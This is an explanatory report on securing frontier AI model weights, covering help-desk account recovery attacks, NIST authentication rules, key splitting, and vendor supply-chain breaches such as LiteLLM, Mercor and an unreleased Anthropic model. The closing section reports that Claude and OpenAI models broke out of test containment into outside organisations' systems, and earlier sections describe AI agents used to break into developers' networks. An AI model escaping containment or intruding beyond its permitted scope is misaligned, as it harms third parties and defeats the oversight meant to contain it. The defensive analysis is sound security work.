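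From January 2023, Clorox's written procedure required agents to send callers to an identity-checking tool called MyID. If the tool was unavailable, agents were to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Many colleagues know those facts, and an outsider can often find them online, so an agent who followed the fallback rule exactly might still have let the impostor in.

Multi-factor authentication protected some Instagram users but not Clorox, because the help desk could replace the second authenticator as easily as the password. The help desk agents also changed the phone number, so later codes would go to the impostor.

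### From a recovered account to the weights

There appears to be no public case in which someone used account recovery to steal a frontier model's weights. The Instagram and Clorox incidents show that recovery can give an impostor a working account, but someone who wanted weights would usually have more to do. In a well-run laboratory, the intruder could still face several barriers:

- The employee's account may have no permission to reach the weights.
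- The storage system may accept connections only from computers that the company manages.
- Opening the storage system may require a separate login with a hardware key.
- The stored files may be encrypted, with separate controls on who can obtain the key.
- A second person may have to approve the request.
- The network may limit how much data can leave, and its monitoring may raise an alarm.

Barriers like these reduce the risk a great deal if they are independent. Suppose recovery has a 5% chance of letting an impostor in, and each of three later barriers stops nine intruders out of ten. The impostor's chance of getting past recovery and all three barriers is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 20,000. If the recovered account belongs to an administrator who can grant permissions and approve new computers, two of the three barriers no longer protect against the impostor, and the chance rises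 to one in 200.

The Clorox intruder allegedly moved this way, from an ordinary employee's account to that of someone in IT security. A laboratory should therefore apply its strictest recovery rules both to the engineers who handle weights and to anyone who can reset another person's authenticators, change permissions or approve a computer, including help desk staff with those powers. All of these people can remove barriers for an attacker.

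An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives some idea of what an ordinary account at a frontier developer can reach. Researchers from the security company Hacktron exploited a flaw in the outside software that runs OpenAI's community forum and got into employees' ChatGPT accounts using session tokens, not account recovery. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI* reports that one employee's account let them read files in a private code repository. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told Mint that the repository holds many of the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its model weights. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that some employees had also connected their accounts to other services, including internal email.

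The researchers proposed a harmless change to one file as proof of their access, and OpenAI did not accept it. OpenAI said its review found only "limited reads" of information about the repository and of code changes. This is modest evidence that OpenAI kept its weights further from employees' everyday accounts than it kept its code. We cannot tell from this how far a determined thief could have gone, because the researchers stopped when they realised they could reach sensitive data.

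### NIST's current rules

NIST grades logins by authenticator assurance level (AAL). AAL1 accepts a single factor such as a password, AAL2 requires two factors, and AAL3 also requires a cryptographic key that software cannot copy out of its hardware. NIST uses a separate scale, from IAL1 to IAL3, to grade how carefully an organisation checked a person's identity when it opened the account. At IAL3, a trained staff member checks the person on site and records a biometric such as a fingerprint or a facial photograph.

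The guidelines recognise four general methods of recovery:

- **Saved codes.** The organisation issues a long random code at enrolment, and the user keeps it offline, for instance on paper. Each code works once.
- **Issued codes.** The organisation sends a code of at least six digits to an address that the user registered earlier. It expires after ten minutes if sent by text message or phone call, and after 24 hours if sent by email.
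- **Recovery contacts.** A trusted associate receives the code and passes it on, with up to 24 extra hours to do so.
- **Repeated identity proofing.** The organisation repeats some or all of its original identity check and confirms that the result matches the existing account.

To recover an AAL2 account, a user must present two codes obtained by different methods, present one code and a remaining authenticator, or repeat identity proofing. Issued codes depend on somebody else's security, and requiring different methods guards against this weakness. For example, a company that texts a code is trusting the phone company not to transfer the user's number to an impostor's SIM card. RAND cites a criminal ring that used such transfers to steal $400 million in cryptocurrency from 50 people in the United States.

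The recovery rule for AAL3 depends on how the organisation first verified the person's identity. If it did so at IAL3, it must compare the person's biometric with the one it recorded on site. If it used a weaker check, the AAL2 rules apply, so an employee might log in every day with the strongest kind of hardware key but need only a printed code and an emailed code to replace it. By the argument above, the account is then only as secure as those codes. A laboratory that wants recovery to be as strong as its best logins has to enrol staff in person from the beginning, because otherwise it has no trustworthy biometric to compare.

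NIST also permits other methods, including recovery through a support agent, if the organisation bases them on a risk analysis and documents them. Each organisation therefore largely decides how its help desk handles recovery. Clorox had a documented procedure, and the dispute is partly about whether anyone followed it.

Every recovery must trigger a notice to the account holder. NIST requires organisations to support at least two notification addresses per account, send the notice to every electronic address on file, and explain how to report a recovery that the holder did not request. For an AAL3 account, they must also send a letter. Software can send all of these automatically, so agents don't have to remember to do it.

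NIST tells organisations to treat any authenticator a user reports lost as stolen, and to suspend or cancel it promptly. It accepts that they will sometimes cancel one in error, because leaving a stolen authenticator active usually does more harm.

### Stricter recovery for people with access to weights

A laboratory can set stricter requirements than NIST's for the few people who can access its weights or reset the logins of people with that access.

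The cheapest improvement is to make recovery rare by giving every engineer a spare hardware key to keep in a safe place. An engineer who loses one key can then log in with the other. NIST recommends that users keep at least two separate means of logging in. Suppose a laboratory has 50 engineers and each key has a 10% chance of being lost in a given year. With one key each, the laboratory handles about five recoveries a year. With two keys stored apart, only about 1% of engineers lose both in the same year, which means about one recovery every two years, and fewer if people replace lost keys quickly. Staff can then treat any recovery request as unusual and take their time over it. A thief could steal the spare, so it should require a PIN or fingerprint and should not be kept in the same bag as the first key.

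When recovery is unavoidable, the company can require an in-person check by a manager who knows the employee. A help desk agent on the phone can judge only a voice and some facts. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, notes that in-person checks do not eliminate fraud but are much harder to attack on a large scale than a purely online service. That advantage matters less to a laboratory, which worries more about one well-prepared impostor than thousands of casual ones, but an impostor who has to appear in person still risks arrest and has to resemble a particular employee. Remote staff could go to the nearest company office.

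A waiting period gives the real employee time to object. If an employee has a 60% chance each day of noticing a warning about a recovery they did not request, a three-day wait gives them a 94% chance of noticing it in time. That would cut an impostor's 5% chance of success to about 0.3%. The warning has to reach the employee through a channel the impostor does not control, so it should go to the old addresses and phone numbers as well as any new ones. An attacker may wait until the employee is on holiday, so it helps to notify a manager too.

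These measures all make it harder for an attacker to get through recovery. A laboratory could also have recovery restore less access than a login gives. An employee who recovered an account would get back email and ordinary documents, but would lose access to the weights until someone responsible for the weights approved it again. This goes beyond NIST's recovery rules. Under a comparable NIST rule for sessions, an organisation may treat a session as less trustworthy than the login that began it, but never as more trustworthy.

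With all of these measures in place, recovery might go as follows. An engineer who has lost both keys reports the loss on Monday morning. The company suspends the keys, cancels the engineer's session tokens and removes the account's access to the weights. That afternoon the engineer goes to the office, where a manager and a security officer confirm the engineer's identity and compare a biometric with the one on file. The engineer leaves with two new keys and a working email account. Automatic notices go to the engineer's old contact details, the manager and the person responsible for the weights. On Thursday, if nobody has objected, the person responsible for the weights checks that the engineer still needs access and restores it.

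An impostor who passed Monday's checks would have had three days with an employee's email but no access to the weights. In that time the impostor could still read confidential research or write to colleagues in the employee's name, so the company should watch a newly recovered account closely. Insiders are a separate problem, and NIST says authentication can do virtually nothing about a user who colludes with an attacker.

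### Lockouts and informal workarounds

Strict recovery may lead people who cannot get their work done through the official procedure to find an unofficial one. The comparison of wrong acceptances and wrong refusals leaves out this risk. A colleague might lend a laptop that is already logged in, or an administrator might create a temporary account as a favour. These workarounds leave no recovery record and trigger no notices.

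NIST warns in its rules on sessions that asking people to prove their identity continually encourages workarounds, such as storing a PIN where software can enter it automatically. RAND cites figures showing that 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes and 62% share them by text message or email. Neither source measures how people respond to strict recovery, but both suggest that a company should expect some staff to put convenience first.

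Suppose a laboratory tightens its recovery procedure so that an attacker's chance of fooling it falls from 5% to 1%. If staff frustrated by the stricter procedure then adopt a workaround that gives the attacker a separate 4% chance, the overall risk returns to about 5%. The laboratory may even be worse off, because it can monitor its recovery procedure but may not know that the workaround exists.

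Loosening the rules for everyone is a poor answer, as the Instagram takeovers showed. Meta introduced a faster recovery system in response to a real complaint about slow recovery, and a single missing check exposed thousands of users. At the other extreme, according to IDPro, Reddit lets users recover an account with a backup code but offers nothing to someone who has lost the code, the password and the second device. IDPro suggests that either approach may be right, depending on the threat. Losing an account permanently is tolerable on a discussion site like Reddit, because the user can open another. An employer does not need to be that strict, because it knows its staff and can always check them in person.

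A laboratory can remove most of the temptation to borrow a colleague's account by separating ordinary work from access to the weights. The engineer described above, for example, has email and documents again by Monday evening. With spare keys, most people never need the recovery procedure. Keys that software cannot copy are also more awkward to share than passwords, since the owner has to hand over the object and can't use it in the meantime. The laboratory needs a separate emergency procedure for system failures that cannot wait until Thursday, because staff will otherwise improvise their own.

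Strict rules also let an attacker cause disruption by falsely reporting an engineer's keys as lost, which could shut that engineer out of the weights at a critical moment. NIST's rules limit the damage by allowing an organisation to suspend a suspect authenticator temporarily and reinstate it once the owner logs in with another valid one and requests reinstatement. An engineer with a spare key could reverse a false report about the first key in minutes, while one without a spare would have to complete the full recovery procedure.

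## Encryption keys, backups and emergency access

Encrypted weights are useless to a thief without the encryption key, so the developer has to control who can obtain that key, including anyone who could restore it after a loss. The encryption key is different from the hardware security key an employee uses to log in.

### How a server obtains the key

RAND sets a minimum of 128-bit encryption at SL1 and 256-bit encryption at SL2. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, so an attacker has to get the key from someone or something that has it. From SL2, RAND also expects developers to hold every key in a key management system, a service that stores keys and controls who may use them. In a typical design, a server that is about to run a model goes through four steps:

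1. The server fetches the encrypted weights and the data key that decrypts them. The data key is itself encrypted under a master key, which stays inside the key management system.
2. The server proves its identity and asks the system to decrypt the data key.
3. The system checks the server's permissions, records the request and returns the data key. Some systems also demand attestation, a signed statement of what the server is running.
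4. The server decrypts the weights into memory and starts answering requests.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit task force, calls for hardware-protected key storage and for AI chips to have their own key storage that the surrounding machine cannot read.

Such hardware makes a key hard to copy, but several people may still be able to use it. An administrator who can edit the system's permissions can approve a server of their own, and so can anyone able to reset that administrator's login. Anyone with a backup of the master key can bypass the system. All of these people can in effect read the weights, even if none of them is on the list of staff with access.

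A new encryption key cannot open a file that was locked with the old one, so a lost key cannot be reset like a forgotten password. A service can issue a new password because it still controls the account. Regaining access to encrypted weights requires either restoring a saved copy of the key or resetting the login of someone who is allowed to use the key. If neither is possible, nobody can read the file again.

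Replacing a key after a theft also gives only limited protection. Barker and Barker (2025), in *Recommendation for Key Management*, draft US government guidance, tell organisations to replace every key affected by a compromise. This protects files encrypted from then on, but a thief who has both the old files and the old key can still read those files. RAND gives the example of DVD encryption, which became permanently useless after its decryption key leaked by accident.

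### Preparing for a lost key

A developer can prepare for the loss of a key in several ways, and each creates something new to steal or misuse.

| Arrangement | What it consists of | When it helps | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key backup | A second copy of the key, stored separately | The working copy is lost or corrupted | Anyone who can reach the second copy |
| Key escrow | A copy of the key held by another party | The developer has lost its own copies | The other party's staff, and anyone who breaks in there |
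| Emergency access | A prepared way to get the key without normal approval | The usual approvers or systems are unavailable | Anyone who has the power or can fake an emergency |
| Spare copy of the weights | Another set of the files, preferably under a different key | The files are damaged, or their key is gone for good | Anyone who can reach the spare files and their key |

Barker and Barker distinguish a backup, which duplicates a key still in use, from an archive, which preserves a retired key so that old files stay readable. The organisation can run the archive itself or use a trusted third party, which is a form of escrow. The archive must also be encrypted, which adds another key to manage.

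Suppose each copy of a key has a 2% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost. Adding a backup to a single copy cuts the developer's risk of lockout from 5% to 0.25%, because both copies would have to be lost, but raises the risk of theft from 2% to about 4%, because a thief needs only one of them. With five full copies, lockout is almost impossible, but the risk of theft is 9.6%.

Barker and Barker describe the same trade-off between keeping operations going and exposing the key. They advise deciding case by case, and say it may be better not to save a key if the organisation can carry on without it. A frontier developer can sometimes carry on without a key, because if one of its machines still has the weights in memory and can save them, the developer can encrypt a fresh copy under a new key. This would not work with a server designed never to export weights.

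### Emergency access to the keys

Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give certain people "break glass" access to sensitive information, including every relevant encryption key. RAND's examples are operations engineers, the legal department and law enforcement. They may have this access for administration, legal compliance or emergencies.

RAND is particularly concerned about this route because it bypasses many defences at once and often leads to material that is hard to reach otherwise. Some of these departments also know little about technology, which makes them easier to attack. RAND gives no figures on how common the practice is and no example of a theft that used it, so the warning is based on the experts' experience.

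Few uses of emergency access require the weights. A lawyer responding to a court order is more likely to need emails, contracts or records of who used a model. An engineer repairing a failed service needs the servers to reload the model, which the servers can do without showing the engineer the key. A developer could therefore keep emergency access to its other systems but exclude the keys to the weights.

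The hardest case is a failure of the key management system, because no server could then load the model. A second system at another site would cover this, but it would also be a second place to steal the master key from. Under the US government's general security controls, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, organisations should consider the risks of two-person approval when public safety requires an immediate response. Such approval would not delay shutting down a dangerous model, because shutdown requires no key.

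### RAND's rule against recovering keys

At SL5, RAND allows no alternative way to get to the keys that protect the weights, no system for retrieving a key and nobody an employee can appeal to. If someone loses the password or security key, "those data are lost forever". Having no recovery procedure prevents an impostor from talking their way through one.

The drawback is that an ordinary mistake becomes permanent. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its online election because one of its three trustees permanently lost their part of the key, and counting the votes required all three parts, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) reports. The design was meant to stop two trustees from colluding, which the association seems to have considered a much greater risk than locking itself out, according to heise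 online's *WTF*. For the repeat election, it decided to require only two of the three trustees.

RAND puts security well above availability at SL5, even when a system is down. Thiergart and colleagues, also writing about SL5, list availability as an objective alongside secrecy and integrity. A developer that wants both security and availability needs a way to restore a lost key that no one person can use alone.

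### Splitting a key among several people

Threshold secret sharing divides a key into *n* shares. Any *k* of them can rebuild the key, and fewer than *k* give no information about it. Cutting the key into pieces would not protect it in this way, because someone with four-fifths of a 256-bit key would have only about 51 bits left to guess. A computer testing a billion keys a second would find them in about a month at most.

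The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses points on a curve. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two holders should be able to rebuild it. The developer picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder a different point on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine a line, so any two holders can work out where it crosses the axis. A person who has only (1, 10) can draw a line from it to any value on the axis, so one point reveals nothing about the key.

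To require three holders to rebuild the key, the developer uses a parabola, because three points determine a parabola. In general, requiring *k* holders takes a curve of degree *k* − 1. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that every possible key remains equally likely to someone with too few shares.

Suppose again that each share has a 2% chance of theft and a 5% chance of loss, independently of the others. A thief needs at least *k* shares:

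chance of theft = sum, for *i* from *k* to *n*, of C(*n*, *i*) × 0.02^*i* × 0.98^(*n* − *i*)

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders out of *n*. For a three-out-of-five scheme, the sum is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵, or about 0.008%. A lockout occurs when fewer than *k* shares survive, which in this scheme means at least three holders have lost theirs.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
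|---|---|---|
| One key | 2% | 5% |
| Two full copies of the key | 4% | 0.25% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0008% | 14.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | Almost zero | 22.6% |

Compared with a single key, a 3-of-5 scheme, in which any three of five holders can recover the key, makes theft about 260 times less likely and lockout about 40 times less likely. An ordinary backup lowers one risk only by raising the other. Requiring all five holders makes theft almost impossible but gives the developer a more than one-in-five chance of being locked out. The cryptographers' association made the same kind of mistake when it required all three of its holders.

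People cannot combine their shares of a key every time a server restarts, so a developer would mainly use this method to back up the master key or to protect stored weights that nobody needs from day to day. RAND's SL5 rule, read literally, forbids the backup, because the shares would be another way to retrieve the key. It seems to permit using the method for stored weights, where combining shares is the only way to open the files.

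Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise sensitive operations on the most capable models and the keys that protect them. They would let a developer enforce this by splitting the secret or by using software that collects approvals. With approval software, a complete key still exists, and an administrator who can alter the software may be able to obtain it. If the key is split, there is no complete key to steal until the holders combine their shares, but malicious software on the computer they use could copy it then. The association's voting system reduces this danger by having each trustee contribute a share of the decryption instead of handing over a key.

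### When one help desk can reset every holder

The table assumes that stealing one share does not make it easier to steal the next. If the five holders instead keep their shares in ordinary company accounts, and one help desk can reset all five accounts, an attacker who controls the help desk can collect three shares as easily as one.

If the attacker has a 1% chance of doing this, the overall chance of theft under 3-of-5 rises roughly 130-fold, from 0.008% to about 1%. Requiring all five holders does not help, because the help desk can reset the other two as well. If the attacker's chance is 2%, the five shares protect the key no better than one person would.

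A developer can avoid this by storing the shares where normal account recovery cannot reach them, for example on separate hardware devices or on paper in different safes. Whoever replaces a lost share should not be able to replace the others. Shares can also be lost together. A fire could destroy all five if they are in the same building, and a manufacturing fault could disable five identical devices.

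Dividing the key among people also defends against insiders, because a single dishonest holder cannot rebuild it, although three working together can. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce general controls that include a suggestion to rotate the people who give approval, to make collusion harder.

### Losing a model compared with having it stolen

A strict arrangement makes sense if a theft would be much worse than a lockout. A developer permanently locked out of a model still has its data, its code and the staff who know how to train another. It loses months of work and the cost of training, which was nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra.

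Suppose a lockout costs $200 million and a theft costs $100 million, the figure used for the invented laboratory. The expected loss is $12 million with one key, about $45 million with 5-of-5 and about $240,000 with 3-of-5. If a theft cost $10 billion instead, the expected loss would be about $1 million with 3-of-5 and $4.5 million with 4-of-5. Requiring 4-of-5 rather than 3-of-5 becomes worthwhile only when a theft costs about 280 times as much as a lockout, or $56 billion.

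Requiring a fourth holder makes more sense against a more capable attacker. If a state agency had a 20% chance of stealing each share, it would have a 5.8% chance of getting three of the five but only a 0.7% chance of getting four. The extra holder would then pay for itself if a theft cost more than about $84 million. The choice of threshold therefore depends heavily on the expected attacker, which is a reason to accept a higher risk of lockout at SL5 than at lower levels. A lockout also mainly harms the developer and its customers and, unlike a theft, ends when they have a replacement.

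Keeping separate copies of the weights lowers the cost of requiring more shares to recover a key. If the developer can restore a model from another site for $2 million, losing one key costs only that much. With the original 2% chance of theft per share, the theft cost above which 4-of-5 is the better choice would then fall from $56 billion to about $560 million. RAND allows several protected installations, each with its own copy, so even under its SL5 rule a developer could lose a key without losing the model.

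The spare copy needs its own key and its own holders, because losing a shared key would make both copies unreadable. If each copy has a separate 3-of-5 arrangement, the chance of losing both is about one in 750,000. The chance that a thief can unlock at least one of them doubles, but only to 0.016%.

### Forgotten and less protected copies

These figures apply only to copies that the developer knows about and has encrypted. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights were sometimes still kept on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Keeping them there would fall short of SL2, which allows weights only on servers. The speaker expected developers to restrict weights increasingly to data centres.

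RAND's examples from other sectors show how easily portable copies of data can be lost, stolen or improperly discarded. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving members of the military. An employee of London's Heathrow Airport dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street containing details of security patrols and camera locations. Several companies threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data. A model of several terabytes is too large for most USB sticks but can fit on a few discarded drives.

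At SL2, RAND expects a developer either to prevent unapproved copies or to search its network for them regularly. At SL3, weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make copies themselves. At most 20 people can copy the full weights, and each new copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND also suggests placing a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee uses, so that any attempt to open it raises an alarm. Many experts think such decoys are ineffective.

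Encryption offers some protection for copies that a search misses. Once the developer destroys every copy of a key, including any in backups, archives or escrow, all files encrypted with it become unreadable, wherever they are. Barker and Barker therefore tell organisations to destroy all traces of a key when they remove it from backup storage. If a developer archives its old keys indefinitely, its forgotten files stay readable. Destroying a key also does not protect copies that a researcher decrypted and saved.

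## Vendors whose software or staff can reach a developer's systems

Even if a developer knows where every copy of its weights is and who holds every key, it still depends on vendors. Their programs run on its machines, and some of their staff can log in to its accounts.

### Three kinds of vendor dependency

RAND distinguishes three kinds, which need separate defences.

| Kind | Examples | What an attacker gains from the vendor | Past case |
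|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the developer uses | Chat software, login services, laptops, security keys | A program or an account inside the developer's network | SolarWinds, whose compromise affected Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and the Pentagon |
| Outside code built into the developer's own | Open-source libraries, build tools | Code that runs with the developer's own permissions | A popular JavaScript package that stole cryptocurrency keys in 2018 |
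| Vendors with access to information | Code-hosting sites, data suppliers, security contractors | The developer's data, or the logins the vendor's staff use | The US Office of Personnel Management, where attackers used a subcontractor's stolen credential |

Services and equipment include almost everything a company buys. RAND's list includes items from computers and AI chips to printers and the wiring in the walls. Cloud companies that host weights are also in this category, though unlike most vendors they store the weights on their own machines. A vendor can also be hostile. In Operation Rubicon, the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. The purchase gave them access to classified information from dozens of countries for decades.

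Outside code often makes up most of an organisation's software. RAND cites a finding that 48% of open-source codebases contained at least one known high-risk flaw. Some flaws are accidental, such as Log4Shell, which existed in a common logging tool for nearly a decade. Attackers also plant flaws, and the malicious code in one JavaScript package went unnoticed for nearly two months while people downloaded the package 8 million times.

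A vendor with access to a developer's data can lose it even if nobody breaches the developer's network. RAND's examples include specialists who configure servers and outside firms that handle security alerts. An outsourced help desk like the one Clorox used is even more dangerous, because its agents can give out logins.

### How an intruder inherits a vendor's access

An attacker who controls a vendor can often skip the developer's login page, because the vendor already has the access it needs to do its work.

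Session tokens are one way a vendor can have access to a developer's systems. Suppose an employee connects a note-taking app to the company's calendar. The calendar service gives the app a token so that it can keep working when the employee is away. If the app's maker has a thousand business customers, one break-in there could yield tokens for all of them. An attacker may also be able to forge tokens. RAND describes an attack on Microsoft's Outlook in which the intruders obtained a cryptographic key, used it to create fake tokens and entered the accounts of dozens of organisations.

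Automatic updates give vendors a different kind of access, because a company that turns them on agrees in advance to run whatever the vendor sends. Vendors normally sign their updates cryptographically so that customers can check the origin, but this check is reliable only if the vendor keeps control of its signing key. RAND reports that attackers used signing keys stolen from Microsoft in hundreds of malicious programs.

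Support staff often have permission to look into customers' accounts or reset their logins. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ got into Okta, which runs the login systems of many other companies, through a third-party vendor that had access to Okta's systems. RAND says the breach enabled the group to access 366 companies. But Okta's final investigation described 366 as the most customers that could have been affected, and found that the intruder had entered the accounts of two during 25 minutes in control of a support engineer's computer. The larger number is still a fair measure of how many customers one outside support worker could reach.

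Okta disclosed another breach in October 2023, this time of its customer support system. Customers had uploaded recordings of their browser activity to help Okta's staff diagnose faults, and some of the recordings contained working session tokens. According to Okta, the intruder obtained files from 134 customers and used tokens to take over sessions at five of them.

A frontier developer has particular reason to worry about its login service, because many other systems rely on it to verify users' identities. A separate hardware-key login for the weight storage would limit the damage if the login service were compromised.

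The support engineer in the 2022 case also worked for one of Okta's own vendors, a company Okta's customers had not chosen. If each of a developer's 40 vendors relies on 40 others, up to 1,600 more companies may matter to its security. The developer probably has no contract with most of them and may not know their names.

### Many small risks

A developer can have dozens of vendors that each seem safe. If each of *n* vendors has an independent chance *p* of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is:

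1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 40 vendors at an assumed 0.5% each, that is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. Over five years it rises to 63%.

The chance of losing the weights is lower, because the attacker would still have to get from the vendor's access to the files, and most vendors have no access that would bring an attacker close to them. Suppose a breach at any of four important vendors has a 5% chance of leading to the weights, and a breach at any of the other 36 has a 0.05% chance. The four then contribute about 0.1% a year and the 36 about 0.009%, for a total annual chance of roughly one in 900.

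The number of vendors is therefore a poor measure of the risk to the weights. If the developer dropped all 36 minor vendors, its chance of a vendor breach would fall from 18% to 2%, but the risk to its weights would fall by only 8%. Halving the 5% figure for the four important vendors, for instance by requiring another approval before any of them can reach the weights, would reduce that risk by 46%.

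The formula also assumes that vendors are breached independently. Suppose instead that all 40 use the same component, that a flaw in it is the only way to breach them, and that the chance of this happening is 0.5% each year. The annual chance of at least one breach falls from 18% to 0.5%, but any breach would affect all 40 vendors at once. Both cases average one vendor breach every five years. A developer would find it much harder to recover from 40 simultaneous breaches than from one, and it could not rely on one vendor's product to catch a failure in another's.

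### From LiteLLM to Mercor to Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, compromised open-source software led to a data breach at a company that supplies AI developers, and people reportedly used information from that breach to find an unreleased Anthropic model. The evidence that the software led to the breach is stronger than the evidence that people used the breached information to find the model.

| Event | Confirmed by the company involved | Reported or claimed by others |
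|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM compromise, March 24 | Two malicious versions, designed to steal passwords and keys, were available for about 40 minutes | A hacking group called TeamPCP was responsible |
| Mercor data breach | The LiteLLM compromise affected Mercor and thousands of other companies | Lapsus$ took as much as four terabytes, possibly including details of customers' AI projects |
| Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, April | Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment | A contractor's access and information from the Mercor breach helped a group find the model |

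LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program send requests to many AI services through one interface. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces an attack on the library to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically on its own code. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM's system ran the tampered version because LiteLLM had not specified which version to use. The scanner shared an environment with the steps that publish new releases, where long-lived publishing passwords were stored. The attackers took those passwords and used them to put their own versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software.

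FutureSearch was the first to report the malicious release to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched each computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, cites the security firm Snyk's estimate that people typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Even at one million a day, there would be about 28,000 downloads in the 40 minutes the release was available, though not all would fetch the newest version.

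Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* also cites a TechCrunch report that "fake security credentials" from a company called Delve led to the breach of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's explanation does not mention Delve. The two accounts may be compatible if "credentials" means certificates of good security practice rather than logins, but a false certificate could only have hidden LiteLLM's weaknesses, not given anyone access.

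Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports Mercor's statement that it was one of thousands of firms affected by the attack. Lapsus$ then said it had Mercor's data and published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan writes that it was unclear how the gang got the data and that Mercor did not answer questions about the gang's claims. Mercor has therefore confirmed that it had a breach but not how much data it lost. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor over the breach, according to Tom's Hardware.

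Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported the unauthorised use of Mythos on April 21, relying on one unnamed person and documents seen by its reporters. Anthropic had offered Mythos to only a small number of companies because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. A handful of people reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to Bloomberg, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, they belonged to a private Discord channel about unreleased models and combined one person's access as a worker at an Anthropic contractor with common internet research tools.

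*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that data from the Mercor breach revealed some of Anthropic's past practices, which helped the group guess where the model was. According to Tom's Hardware, the group guessed from how Anthropic had named earlier models, and gave Mythos only simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attracting attention.

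Anthropic confirmed only part of this. It told CBS News (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*) that it had not detected a breach outside the vendor's environment or a compromise of its own systems. It does not seem to have confirmed that the Mercor data played any role. On the reported facts, the group also needed the contractor's access and might have found the model without Mercor's data, so Tom's Hardware goes too far in writing that Anthropic was breached because of the Mercor breach.

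The group sent requests to a running model without authorisation, and in the Mercor breach a vendor lost data. None of these accounts describes anyone copying weights. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but he offered no evidence for this.

The contractor was an insider, so stronger login checks at the vendor would not have helped. If the reports are right, an account meant for other work could use Mythos once its owner knew the model's address. A developer can prevent this by checking, for every request, whether the account may use that model. An address is easy to guess or leak, so security should not depend on keeping it secret.

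### The break-in through Anthropic's business software

In October 2026, Cathedral, a young security company, was taking part in a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws in Anthropic's systems. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), which follows a Washington Post report, says Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to get in through vendor software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models.

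Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Anthropic said that the researchers had not reached source code or model weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

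Both companies have an interest in their version. Infobae notes that Cathedral sells security services and benefits from an alarming report. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He called them significant and said Anthropic could have done much better, but also described connections to outside software as a huge problem for any company.

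Infobae compares a modern AI laboratory to two companies, one that guards its model like a vault and another that pays salaries and schedules meetings with the same tools as a shoe factory. The comparison fits the known facts, since Cathedral got into the office systems and, by Anthropic's account, did not reach the weights. Those facts are weaker evidence that the protections around the weights would stop a thief, who would not have stopped to report the access as Cathedral did. Cathedral says it limited what it looked at, so we do not know whether it tried to go further.

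### One testing company, several developers

Developers also hire outside companies to test their models, sometimes before release. In August 2026, Ofonagoro reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that incidents at all three developers had one testing vendor in common.

The Deep View reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during tests with Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and that none of the three noticed. Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts. It began the review after a July 2026 test in which a third-party component failed to contain OpenAI's models and they reached systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

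In Anthropic's cases, its own models carried out the intrusions, and the reports do not describe a theft of weights. A shared vendor also does not prove that the vendor was at fault, because a company that tests hacking skills for several developers is likely to be involved in many incidents of this kind, whoever made the mistake.

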